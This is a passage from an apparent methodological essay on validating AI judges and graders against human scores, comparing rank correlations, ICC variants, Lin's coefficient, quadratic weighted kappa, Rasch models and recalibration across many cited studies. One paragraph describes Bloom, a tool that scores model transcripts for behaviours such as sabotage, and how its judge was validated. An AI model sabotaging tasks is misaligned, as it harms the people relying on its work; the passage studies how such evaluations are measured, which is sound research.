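Nine systems form 36 pairs. The two best judges ordered two of these pairs differently from the human voters, and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently. Before collecting the judges' verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that the median Kendall correlation would exceed .8, but it was .67.

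The kappas are low partly because of the human reference. One user's vote is a noisy measure of quality, and Han and Kim left out human ties but let the judges declare them, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. But some of the judges' errors affected some systems more than others. For example, all five judges rated the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did.

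The argument that rank correlation survives any monotone change of scale is also weaker when scores are averaged, because such a change can reverse the order of the averages. Suppose a human gives two answers from system X scores of 5 and 5, and two from system Y scores of 2 and 7. X has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. An AI that gives the last answer 10 and otherwise copies the human has a Spearman rho of 1 across the four answers, but its averages put Y ahead, 6 to 5. A shared offset or uniform compression can't cause this reversal. A straight-line relation is therefore useful when the aim is to rank systems by average score, and Pearson r measures how close the scores come to one.

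This problem does not arise when answers are scored only as right or wrong and the judge treats all systems alike. Suppose that, for every system, the judge accepts a share b of the right answers and a smaller share a of the wrong ones. If a share p of a system's answers are right, the judge accepts a share a + (b − a)p of all its answers, which rises with p. The judge therefore ranks the systems correctly, even if it is far too lenient. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that treating all systems alike is enough to recover the true ranking with two score levels, but not with three or more.

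A correlation across systems is also imprecise, because most studies have few systems. Gao and colleagues tested this with 32 automatic metrics and data sets that contained 5 to 16 systems. They split the inputs into random halves, ranked the metrics on each half by their correlation with human scores, and compared the two rankings. The rankings had an average Kendall correlation of .77 when they used Pearson r on all the individual responses pooled, but only .49 when they used Spearman rho on the system averages. Someone who chooses a judge by its system-level correlation may therefore choose differently with another sample of inputs. The correlation also depends on how much the systems differ. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that a varied set can give a high correlation even if the judge can't separate the best few.

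### Two studies that validated by rank

Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) used both levels in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*. Seven language models answered 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases, and three specialist physicians scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The researchers used the best model's answers as a reference for the AI judges, which left 150 answers from six models to judge. On these, the Spearman correlation with the physicians' average score was .76 for GPT-4 and .73 for GPT-4o.

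The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the physicians ranked the six models by average score. GPT-4o put the models in the physicians' order, and GPT-4 swapped one pair. This is a good result for anyone choosing a model, although the physicians' order is uncertain at the top, where the three highest averages were 3.53, 3.43 and 3.40. GPT-4o also scored every model 0.07 to 0.45 points higher than the physicians did, which has no effect on tau.

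The evidence is weaker in Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. An AI judge scored all the interpretations, and trained people scored a sample of 60, 12 per model. The Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of the models and the human ranking was .60. With only five models, 21 of the 120 possible orders would match the human ranking at least as well, so a correlation this high could easily be chance.

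Han and colleagues suggest using AI judges only to eliminate weak candidates and people to compare the rest, because the judge and the people agreed on the two weakest models. Two random choices of a bottom pair from five models would match one time in ten, so even this suggestion needs a larger test. A system-level correlation can also come from very small differences in scores. Of the five measures, the judge's coherence scores had the highest correlation with the human ranking (.67), but 59 of the 60 sampled responses had the same coherence score, and four of the five models' averages were within a hundredth of a point of one another.

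### Perfect correlation with every score wrong

The main objection to this view is that every score can be wrong even when the correlation is perfect, as with rater A in the worked example. Real offsets can be large enough to matter. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, had two people and eight versions of a GPT grader score the clinical reasoning of 21 medical students from 1 to 5. The human scores averaged 3.19, while the averages for the eight GPT versions ranged from 3.29 to almost 3.9. No correlation would have shown this difference.

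An offset can't change which students are the best ten, because a ranking doesn't use the level of the scores. But an offset does matter when there is a cut-off by score, such as a pass mark. It also matters if a person scores some students and an AI scores the others, a practice Jung and colleagues advise against.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) mix the two uses in *Bloom*, a report on an Anthropic tool of the same name. The tool puts a language model through many invented scenarios, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for a behaviour such as sabotage. They validated the judge by calculating Spearman's rho between its scores and their own hand scores for 40 transcripts. Of 11 judge models, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation (.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (.75). But Bloom's headline result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. A judge that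 scored every transcript two points too low could have a correlation close to 1 and miss every transcript that a person would score 7 or 8.

Gupta and colleagues recognised this and also compared the scores in three bands: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 10. Opus 4.1 agreed with people more consistently in the lowest and highest bands than in the middle one. This comparison is better evidence for the headline result than the correlation is, but moving a transcript from 6 to 7 changes that result, and 6 is in the band where agreement was less consistent. The level of the scores may matter less for comparisons between models. Anthropic reports that Bloom's absolute results change with settings such as conversation length, while the ranking of the models stays largely the same.

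Random error also causes more disagreement at a cut-off than a correlation suggests. If two raters' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of .75, and each rater passes the half of the answers they scored higher, they will disagree about 23% of the answers even with no offset. Zhao and colleagues divided the scores in their study into low (1 to 3) and high (4 to 5). The correlation between the physicians' and the AI judges' categories was about .50 for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, well below their Spearman correlations. The division alone would be expected to cause most of that drop, so the drop is weak evidence about GPT-4o's leniency.

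Someone who trusts an AI's ranking can still use a cut-off if they shift it by the offset between the AI's scores and the human's. For example, a pass mark of 8 for rater A passes the same answers as a pass mark of 5 for the human. Neither Pearson r nor Spearman rho measures this offset.

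## The view that a constant difference should not count

Moving the pass mark from 5 to 8 works for rater A because A scores every answer exactly three points too high. It wouldn't work for a rater who also bunched the scores together. On the view behind ICC(3,1), an offset shouldn't count against an AI rater because anyone can subtract it afterwards, but wrong distances between scores should. ICC(3,1) fits this view because offsets are the only kind of disagreement it ignores.

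Some uses of scores need a measure that ignores a constant difference. Suppose a teacher wants to measure how many points students gain between a first draft and a revised one. Rater A adds three points to both drafts, which cancel, so the gain is correct. Rater B halves the distances between scores, so a gain of two points becomes one. Pearson r is 1 for both raters, so it does not distinguish them. ICC(2,1) is only .36 for A, even though A's error has no effect on the gain. ICC(3,1) is 1 for A and .80 for B.

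### The dispute between Bartko, Algina, and Shrout and Fleiss

Psychologists debated this question long before AI raters existed. In *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, Tinsley and Weiss (1975) adopted a rule from a 1951 paper by Ebel that differences in the raters' general level count as error only if they change how the people being rated are finally classified. If the same raters score everyone and the researcher averages their scores, or converts them to ranks first, the levels don't affect anyone's relative position. The levels do count if the researcher compares people scored by different raters or wants the result to hold for new raters.

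Their example has three judges who rate the empathy of ten counsellors on a nine-point scale. The second judge always gives two points more than the first, and the third gives two more than the second. The intraclass correlation is 1 if it excludes these differences and .18 if it counts them as error. The .18 comes from the one-way formula, which is meant for studies where each target has a different set of raters. ICC(2,1) for the same scores is .36.

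In a 1976 *Psychological Bulletin* article, Bartko criticized the practice of ignoring constant differences between raters. His main example was a method from a statistics textbook by Winer, which adjusted for each rater's level before computing the coefficient. The result is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, but also when one rater always scores a fixed amount higher. Any change to the scores that preserves the raters' variances and covariances leaves the coefficient the same, so a reader who sees a 1 can't tell which set of scores produced it. Bartko made the same criticism of Pearson r. He recommended the one-way coefficient, which always counts differences in the raters' levels because it can't separate them from other error.

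According to Shrout and Fleiss, Bartko held that rater reliability should mean only agreement, never consistency. Algina objected in 1978 that generalizability theory, a framework that divides the error in scores by source, already covers the case where the raters studied are the only ones of interest. Bartko repeated his position the same year without directly answering the criticism.

Shrout and Fleiss sided with Algina in 1979 and called Bartko's restriction unwarranted and potentially misleading. Their counterexample is a study in which one judge does all the ratings and the researcher correlates them with another variable. If an AI scores every essay three points too low, for example, the correlation between its scores and the students' later exam results doesn't change.

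Random error does weaken the correlation, by a factor equal to the square root of the scores' reliability, so the researcher needs a reliability coefficient to estimate the loss. The four judges in Shrout and Fleiss's worked example had an ICC(3,1) of .71 and an ICC(2,1) of .29. If the true correlation is .50 and the reliability is .71, the researcher will observe a correlation of about .42. Dividing this by the square root of ICC(3,1) recovers the .50, but dividing it by the square root of the stricter ICC(2,1) gives .78, a large overestimate.

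This refutes the claim that consistency is *never* appropriate. The example works because a correlation ignores the level of the scores. Having only one judge isn't sufficient, since a single judge who marks a whole class against a fixed pass mark can still fail students by being too harsh. A correlation also ignores the spread of the scores. Rater B's compressed scores would correlate with later exam results exactly as well as the human's do, yet B's ICC(3,1) is only .80. The example is therefore a good argument for ignoring offsets but not for penalising compression, and for a rater like B it favours Pearson r.

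Shrout and Fleiss also considered studies in which each judge scores a different batch of targets. If the researcher merges all the scores, differences between the judges' average levels add to the variation, so ICC(2,1) is appropriate. If the researcher analyses each batch separately and then pools the findings, those differences have no effect and ICC(3,1) is appropriate. A large gap between the two coefficients may force the researcher to analyse the batches separately, which takes more work and loses some degrees of freedom. A school that used one AI model for some classes and a second model for the rest would face the same choice.

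### The Linux exam study

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues apply this argument to AI graders. In their example, a model grades every student 0.3 points below the instructors, and adding 0.3 points to each grade would correct it. A model that misjudges which students did better is much harder to correct, so they chose ICC(3,1) to detect that kind of error. They also argue, as a separate point, that the models are the specific systems under test and not a sample from a larger population.

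The four models graded the 1,200 answers twice, once without the instructors' rubric and once with it:

| Model | Rubric | Pearson r | ICC(3,1) | Bias per answer | Mean final grade (out of 10) | Students failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | .811 | .809 | −0.070 | 4.73 | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | .867 | .863 | −0.039 | 5.05 | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | no | .829 | .829 | −0.057 | 4.98 | 44.8% |
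| Gemini 3.0 Pro | yes | .888 | .888 | −0.014 | 5.39 | 41.4% |
| GLM 5 | no | .795 | .793 | −0.093 | 4.61 | 52.9% |
| GLM 5 | yes | .845 | .844 | −0.051 | 5.00 | 48.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | no | .787 | .779 | −0.070 | 4.84 | 45.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | yes | .850 | .847 | −0.016 | 5.40 | 37.9% |
| Instructors | | | | | 5.41 | 42.5% |

Gemini with the rubric scored highest on both coefficients, at .888. The researchers compare this with a human ceiling of .949, but that figure is an ICC(2,1), which is lowered by constant differences between raters, so the comparison favours the models.

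The tilt is slight in this case. The instructors' average Pearson correlation was also .949, so there was almost no offset between them. The quadratic weighted kappa provides a check for the models because, like ICC(2,1), it counts the offset. It was .886 for Gemini with the rubric, and it was never more than .020 below ICC(3,1) in the eight runs. Most answers received either no marks or nearly full marks, so the scores were widely spread and the offsets were small by comparison.

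The same offsets could still matter to students. Without the rubric, GLM had an ICC(3,1) of .793 but failed 52.9% of the students, compared with 42.5% for the instructors. Removing the average offset wouldn't necessarily make the pass rates match. With the rubric, GPT had almost the same mean final grade as the instructors (5.40 against 5.41) but failed only 37.9% of the students.

Subtracting an offset also works only if the offset stays constant, and in this study it changed with the prompt. The rubric brought every model's bias closer to zero, with GLM's going from −0.093 to −0.051. If someone had measured Gemini's bias without the rubric and kept adding 0.057 to each score after introducing the rubric, they would have turned a bias of −0.014 into one of +0.043, which is three times as large.

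The exam had four levels of difficulty: commands that only display information, basic changes to files, structural tasks such as setting permissions, and advanced system management. The ICC(3,1) values do not fall steadily from the first level to the last, although the paper describes agreement as doing so. With the rubric, each model's ICC(3,1) was only .005 to .029 lower on the hardest level than on the easiest. Claude and GLM had their lowest values on the second level, and GPT had its highest there.

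Gemini's offset from the instructors varied with the level of the question. Without the rubric, it gave basic file commands 53.8% of the available marks on average, about 10 percentage points less than the instructors did. On the most advanced questions, its average was about the same with and without the rubric, and slightly above the instructors'. Adding a single constant to every score would leave the marks for basic commands too low and push those for advanced questions further above the instructors'. With the rubric, Gemini was only about 1 point below the instructors on the basic file commands and 1 point above them on the advanced questions.

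An average bias may also come from a few large errors. The researchers read individual responses and found that the AIs often took marks off for a file name that didn't match the model solution, even when the student had correctly created that file in an earlier question. If an AI scores nine answers correctly and the tenth five points too low, its average bias is −0.5. Adding 0.5 to every score would make the nine correct scores wrong and raise the mean absolute error from 0.5 to 0.9.

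### Offsets that change with the course, the criterion and the task

*Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) compared ChatGPT (running o4-mini-high) with two instructors on 930 written responses from three university courses. Each rater scored five criteria from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 15. ChatGPT's totals had an ICC(3,1) of .763 and an overall bias of only −0.10 points against the average of the two instructors, but the offsets within each course were larger.

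But compared with the instructors, the AI scored students 0.44 points too high in the prompt engineering course, 0.50 points too low in Photoshop and 0.59 points too low in AI video. Adding a tenth of a point to every score would not fix this, because the offsets have opposite signs. Relative to the instructors' scores, a prompt engineering student gets about a point more than a student in either of the other courses. The offset also varied by criterion, with AI scores 0.20 points too high on quality and 0.21 points too low on originality.

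ICC(3,1) ignores an offset only if it is the same for every target in the comparison. Pooling the three courses adds the differences between their offsets to the residual disagreement, which lowers the coefficient. Analysing each course alone removes its offset, so nobody could tell from the separate values of .795, .770 and .685 that the AI favoured one course by a point.

A many-facet Rasch model estimates a rater's severity separately from the quality of the work. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, used one to compare ten language models with two human raters. Thirty American college students of Chinese wrote four texts each, and all twelve raters scored every text from 0 to 6. The model has this form:

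ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − τ − δ − β_k

Here P_k is the probability that a particular rater gives a particular text the score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of a score one point lower. The student's ability is θ, the rater's severity is τ, the difficulty of the task is δ, and β_k is the difficulty of moving up from k − 1 to k. These four quantities are in logits, or natural logarithms of odds. If one rater is one logit more severe than another, the more severe rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores rather than the lower are smaller by a factor of 2.7.

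The software estimates all these values together and sets the average severity to zero. Each student's estimated ability is adjusted for the severity of whoever did the scoring. This is useful when different raters score different students, as long as enough of their work overlaps to put the raters on a common scale. The method also accounts for the limits of the scoring scale. A severe rater can take several points off a good text but has little room to mark down one that already deserves a 1, so a constant severity in logits isn't a constant number of points.

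For overall quality, the most severe rater was Gemini 2.0, at 1.25 logits, and the most lenient was one of the two humans, at −0.81. The other human was at −0.20, about 0.6 logits from the first. Eight of the ten models were closer to the second human than the first human was.

Severity was fairly stable across the scoring criteria for some models but not for others. GPT-4's was −0.06 for completing the task and −0.10 for language use. DeepSeek V3's went from −0.30 (lenient) to 0.54 (severe). Each estimate had a standard error of about 0.11, so a shift that large is unlikely to be due to chance. These values are relative to the other raters, since the average is zero for each criterion.

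The offset can also change between similar tasks. GPT-3.5's average was one point above one human rater's on the first email-writing task and 0.6 points below that rater's on the second. The Rasch model above has only one severity value per rater, so it can flag this change but can't correct it. It flags the change through a fit statistic that compares a rater's actual scores with the predicted ones. The expected value is 1, and GPT-3.5's was 1.36, above the limit of 1.3 that Jiao and colleagues used. The sample had only thirty students and all ten models are now old, so the individual severity values are of little use.

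### What a linear recalibration adds

Subtracting a constant can't correct compression. Rater B and the human both average 4, but B gives 3 where the human gives 2, and 5 where the human gives 6. Subtracting one point from B's scores would correct the first and make the second worse. The Rasch model above has the same limitation because it uses the same steps β_k for every rater.

A linear recalibration multiplies the scores as well as shifting them:

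corrected score = a + b × AI score

Multiplying rater B's scores of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 by b = 2 and adding a = −4 gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which match the human's scores exactly.

If a rater shouldn't lose credit for an offset because simple arithmetic can remove it, the rater shouldn't lose credit for compression either. ICC(3,1) penalizes compression, which weakens this argument for using it. Raters B and D both have an ICC(3,1) of .80, but recalibration removes all of B's error, while the best-fitting line reduces D's mean absolute error only from 0.80 to 0.72. Pearson r, which is higher for B, is a better guide to what recalibration can achieve. The case for ICC(3,1) is stronger when people will use differences in points and nobody will rescale the scores first.

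There is also a practical case for treating compression as the more serious fault. Correcting it by doubling the distances between scores also doubles their random error. If the AI gives only whole points, the corrected scores can change only in steps of two points. A curved relation, like rater C's, needs a curved correction, which requires more human scores to estimate than a linear one.

Estimating even a simple offset takes a fair number of human scores. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the differences between the AI's totals and the instructors' average had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. An offset estimated from 30 responses would therefore have a standard error of about 0.4 points, nearly as large as the offsets in the three courses.

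Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of correction. They estimated the corrections from a random 70% of the responses in each course and applied them to the remaining 30%. The limits of agreement in the last column are the range expected to hold 95% of the differences between the AI and the human reference:

| Correction | ICC(3,1) | Pearson r | Mean absolute error | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
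| None | .774 | .799 | 1.62 | −4.29 to 4.19 |
| Constant | .782 | .803 | 1.59 | −4.04 to 4.19 |
| Linear, by course | .782 | .806 | 1.22 | −3.16 to 3.33 |

A constant correction reduced the mean absolute error by 2%, and a linear correction reduced it by 25%. Most of the correctable error therefore came from the AI's scores being too spread out. The AI was harsher than the instructors on weak responses and more generous on strong ones. The gap between its Pearson r and its ICC(3,1) implies that its scores had a standard deviation about 1.3 times that of the human reference.

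ICC(3,1) barely rose when the error fell by a quarter because the recalibration replaced a spread that was too wide with one that was too narrow, and both mismatches lower ICC(3,1) by about the same amount. The spread narrowed because a line fitted by least squares, the usual method, pulls scores towards the average to allow for random error. The corrected scores therefore have a standard deviation only about r times the human one, or .8 times in this case. A line chosen to match the human spread would raise ICC(3,1) to the level of Pearson r, about .80, but would have a larger average squared error. Choosing the correction with the highest ICC(3,1) would therefore not give the most accurate scores for individual students.

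Recalibration helped less with decisions near a cut-off. With a cut-off of 12 points, the linear correction raised the share of responses that the AI and the instructors put on the same side from 68% to 76% overall, and from 61% to 69% among responses the instructors had scored within 1.5 points of the cut-off. Among responses within 1.5 points of a cut-off of 9, agreement was 81% both before and after. These figures come from a single random split of the data, so the small changes are uncertain. Kim and colleagues recommend that people decide the cases near a grade boundary and that users recalibrate the system whenever the course, rubric or model changes.

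## The view that the scores themselves must match

A correction only helps if someone applies it and it still fits the current course, rubric and model. Otherwise students receive the AI's scores as they are. The view behind ICC(2,1) is that validation should test the scores people will use, including any offset. People need agreement when they compare a score with a fixed standard and when different raters score different people. Both situations are common, but Bartko went too far in saying that reliability should always mean agreement.

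### A half-point offset at the pass mark

Suppose ten students take an exam with a pass mark of 5, and an AI gives each of them half a point less than a human expert does:

| | Scores | Students who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3, 4, 4.5, 5, 5, 5, 5.5, 6, 7, 8 | 7 |
| AI | 2.5, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 | 4 |

The AI is perfectly consistent with the human, so Pearson r, Spearman rho and ICC(3,1) are all 1. But the pass rate falls from 70% with the human's scores to 40% with the AI's, because the three students the human gave exactly 5 now fail.

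The example is extreme because so many students are right on the pass mark. In a large class where the human's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the same offset would lower the pass rate from 63% to 50%, still changing the result for about one in eight of all students.

The offset lowers ICC(2,1), but only to .94, because the squared offset of 0.25 is small compared with the two raters' combined variance of 4.13. The coefficient also doesn't depend on the pass mark. If the pass mark were 6.5, the same two students would pass with either rater, and ICC(2,1) would still be .94. The example is a good argument for counting offsets, but it also shows that ICC(2,1) is a poor guide to how many decisions an offset will change. Comparing the raters' pass and fail decisions directly gives that number.

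Even without a pass mark, an offset matters when different raters score different students, for example when a school switches to a harsher model and then compares this year's results with last year's.

A defender of ICC(3,1) would reply that the school should subtract the offset. The school can do this and still compute ICC(2,1) on a new set of answers to test whether the correction worked.

### Lin's concordance correlation coefficient

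ICC(2,1) has two close relatives that often appear in studies of automated scoring. Lawrence Lin introduced one of them in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). It measures how closely pairs of readings fall on the 45-degree line through the origin, which is the line of equality on a scatter plot. VSNi, the company behind the statistics program Genstat, gives the coefficient as Pearson r multiplied by a penalty, C_b:

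ρ_c = r × C_b

C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

Here v is the human's standard deviation divided by the AI's, and u is the difference between their averages (human minus AI) divided by the square root of the product of their standard deviations. If the two raters have the same average and standard deviation, v is 1, u is 0 and C_b is 1, so Lin's coefficient equals Pearson r. A difference in either makes C_b smaller.

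For the four raters in the worked example, the parts are:

| Rater | r | v | u | C_b | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (offset) | 1 | 1 | −1.90 | .36 | .36 |
| B (compressed) | 1 | 2 | 0 | .80 | .80 |
| C (curved) | .89 | 0.45 | 0 | .75 | .67 |
| D (noisy) | .80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | .80 |

Splitting the coefficient this way distinguishes raters B and D, whose totals are both .80.

Lin's coefficient lacks the correction for noise that made ICC(2,1) slightly higher for B, C and D. Programs also differ in whether they divide by n or n − 1 when computing the variances, which can change the coefficient in small samples. With five answers, dividing by n gives rater A .31 instead of .36.

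### Quadratic weighted kappa

The other related index is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, found that studies reported QWK most often, followed by Pearson r and Spearman rho.

QWK is for scores in ordered categories, such as whole points from 1 to 6. It compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement that would occur if each rater kept the same mix of scores but handed them out at random:

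QWK = 1 − (actual disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

"Quadratic" means that each disagreement counts as the square of the difference between the scores, so a one-point difference counts as 1 and a three-point difference as 9.

Rater D differs from the human by one point on four answers and matches on the fifth, so the average squared difference is 0.8. Pairing every one of the human's scores with every one of D's gives an average squared difference of 4. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.8/4 = .80. For rater A, the two averages are 9 and 13, so QWK is 1 − 9/13 = .31.

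These are exactly the values of Lin's coefficient when the variances are divided by n. The average squared difference between two raters is s_x² + s_y² − 2s_xy + D². Random pairing removes the covariance and leaves s_x² + s_y² + D². One minus the ratio of the two is:

QWK = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + D²)

As the number of answers grows, ICC(2,1) and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) approach the same value. Someone who validates an essay grader with QWK has therefore chosen absolute agreement as the target, perhaps without knowing it.

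*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses Lin's formula to approximate QWK and checks the approximation on simulated scores from 0 to 10. The simulation compared the true scores of 1,000 responses with the rounded average of two raters whose errors were random, with no built-in offset. The correlation was .967 and QWK was .961 when the errors had a standard deviation of one point, and they were .802 and .797 when the standard deviation was three points. A QWK well below Pearson r is therefore a sign that the raters' averages or spreads differ.

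Because QWK squares the differences, it penalizes small offsets only lightly. An AI that added one point to each of the human's five scores would never match the human, yet its QWK would be .80, the same as rater D's. The formula for C_b allows an offset of up to 0.47 standard deviations at a QWK of .90, and up to 0.71 at a QWK of .80. The half-point offset in the exam example was only 0.35 standard deviations, but it caused three students in ten to fail.

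QWK has other weaknesses. In *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) tested it on real and synthetic essay scores. They found that its values could be unstable or misleading, depending on the number of essays, how unevenly they were distributed across the score levels and the range of the scale. They recommend variants of Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance differently.

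### Scores from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used absolute agreement to test whether the range of the scale affects how well AI and human scores match. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales with different ranges. They could use fractions on every scale. Some items had fairly clear answers, such as how similar two sentences are, and others were open-ended, such as the quality of a chatbot's reply.

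The researchers averaged the students' scores for each item, averaged the models' scores, and computed ICC(A,1), the other name for ICC(2,1), between the two averages:

| Scale | ICC(A,1) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | .853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | .805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | .840 | 11.5% |

If everyone had doubled their 0–5 scores to get their 0–10 scores, the ICC would have been the same on both scales, so the differences must come from people or models using the scales differently. The models did this on some tasks. After the researchers converted all the scores to a common range, the ICC between a model's own scores on the three scales averaged .958 for moral dilemmas but only .740 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots.

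This is good evidence that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence that 0–5 is the best choice. With 150 items, an ICC near .85 has a margin of error of about .045. The comparison between scales is more precise than that because they were all used on the same items, but the gap between .853 and .840 is still small. The 0–5 scale came first on only four of the six benchmarks.

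One or two male students who used the 0–10 scale unusually may account for much of its low value. The ICC among the six male students was .836 on that scale, compared with about .90 on the other two, while the ICC among the six female students was between .92 and .93 on all three. The models' agreement with the men also fell much further on the 0–10 scale than their agreement with the women did.

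The ICCs in the table are also higher than a user of a single AI judge should expect, because averaging removes some of the noise. On the 0–5 scale, the six models, all now old, had individual ICCs with the students' average ranging from .596 for Mistral-7B to .816 for GPT-4o.

An earlier study had used Pearson r to compare one model's scores across scales. Li and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure because Pearson r ignores shifts in calibration. If a model scored every answer 10 points lower on the 0–100 scale than its 0–5 score implies, r would still be 1. They also point to SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries, where the correlation between the students' and the models' scores was relatively high but the ICC on the 0–5 scale was only .582.

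The argument is sound for anyone who takes a score of 80 at face value, but it doesn't apply to someone who only wants the best summary. ICC(A,1) also doesn't directly measure the size of the errors. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap was nearly the same for SummEval (10.0% of the scale) and the sentence-similarity items (10.2%), but the ICCs were .582 and .905. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average gap as well.

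### The same score from any judge

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* applies ICC(2,1) to AI judges that mark a benchmark, on the grounds that a benchmark needs the same score from any judge. If one judge gave five points more than another, a system marked by the first would appear to beat an equally good system marked by the second, even if the two judges ranked all systems identically.

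The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The six judges were two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it answers). The same six configurations each wrote a sheet of answers, and two extra sheets of known value brought the total to eight. Each judge marked every sheet three times, giving 3,456 verdicts on individual questions.

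On a single round of marking, the ICC(2,1) among the six judges was .922, with a 95% confidence interval of .815 to .966. Differences between the answers made up 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the judges' average levels made up only 0.2%. ICC(2,1) was the right test for this purpose, but ICC(3,1) would have been almost the same because the judges' average levels differed so little.

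Six configurations of two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave similar scores, and the study concludes that a more capable judge adds nothing when it has a rubric. This is mostly convincing, but the averages still differed. Luna at medium effort gave the model-written answers 88.9% of the available marks, and Opus 5 at low effort gave them 84.5%. A benchmark that used one judge for some systems and the other judge for the rest couldn't fairly compare two systems that were two points apart.

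The study then tested which part of the rubric produced the agreement. One group of questions without a published rubric had a much lower ICC, but those questions also differed in other ways. A better test removed parts of the rubric from twelve other questions and had the judges mark the same answers again:

| What the judges received | ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|
| Official answer, marking criteria and score levels | .880 |
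| Official answer only | .888 |
| Neither | .628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well lowered the ICC from .888 to .628 and left the average score 7.4 percentage points higher than with the full rubric. The judges still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread in scores between the six writers' answers shrank to about a third of its former size.

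The result comes from twelve questions and one round of marking per condition. But the drop is large, and the missing official answer is the likely cause, because the questions, answers and judges stayed the same.

### One number for several faults

An ICC(2,1) of .80 in a large sample can come from an AI with an offset of 0.71 standard deviations and no other error, one that halves the distances between scores, or one with the right average and spread but a correlation of only .80 with the human. Readers cannot tell from the coefficient which fault the AI has, or whether recalibration would fix it.

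In *How Far Are We?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared AI scores with human experts' scores for reports that language models had written for a mathematical modelling contest. The ICC(2,1) between the AI and expert scores was .673 when the AI used criteria written for each problem and .012 when it used a general rubric. Liu and colleagues interpret the .012 as virtually no alignment.

That may be true, but the coefficient alone doesn't establish it. Most reports scored between 6.5 and 8.5 out of ten under the general rubric. If the experts' average was four points lower, both sets of scores had a standard deviation of one point and their correlation was .60, ICC(2,1) would be only about .07. The comparison also favoured the problem-specific method, because the experts scored the reports against its criteria. Pearson r and the two averages would have shown how much of the gap was a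 difference in level.

ICC(2,1), Lin's coefficient and QWK also square the offset, which removes its sign. Sunkavalli notes that QWK doesn't show whether a judge is harsher or more lenient than people. Rony and Tan (2025), in *Educational justice*, chose Lin's coefficient over Pearson r to compare six language models with a human marker on 26 student essays. The two best models both had only "fair" agreement with the human, but GPT-4o scored about two points too high on average and GPT-4o mini about two points too low, so they needed opposite corrections.

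Correcting GPT-4o mini's scores for bias would probably have helped little, since two scores it gave the same essay could be expected to differ by up to 8.5 points, far more than the bias. Rony and Tan could see this only because they had calculated the bias and the variation between runs separately.

Two faults can also cancel and produce good agreement by luck. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-480B gave answers in a machine-learning exam 9.52 marks too many on average. Its mean absolute error was 10.10 marks, about twice the 5.13 for the human graders. Telling the model in the prompt to be strict reduced the error, which the researchers attribute to two miscalibrations cancelling each other. The same instruction hardly affected Qwen3-235B, which gave 3.73 marks too many. A high ICC(2,1) obtained this way might not hold if the model, prompt or exam changed.

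### Judges that agree and are wrong

A high ICC(2,1) among AI judges shows that they give the same scores, but those scores may all be wrong. In the Taiwanese study, average scores rose by 7.4 percentage points when the official answer was missing. If every judge's scores had risen by that same amount, the ICC among them would not have changed. Comparing their scores with a human's would reveal such a shared offset, but no human marked the answers in this study.

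The study instead used two extra answer sheets as anchors, whose correct scores were known in advance. One was empty and should have earned nothing, and the other contained the official answers and should have earned full marks. The judges gave the empty sheet zero in all 432 gradings. They gave the official answers 99.0% of the marks on average, and at least 90% in 285 of 288 gradings. The other three gradings were zeros, and in each case the same judge gave the same answer full marks on its other two attempts. The study left both sheets out of the ICC because any judge can tell an empty answer from a perfect one, so including them would have inflated the coefficient.

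Anchors take little effort to add, and they would expose a judge that gave marks for blank answers or denied full marks to a perfect one. But recognizing the official answer is an easy test for a judge that has that answer in its prompt. Without it in the prompt, the official answers' average score fell to 95.7%. Eight of the 24 questions, including the essays, had no official answer and therefore no upper anchor.

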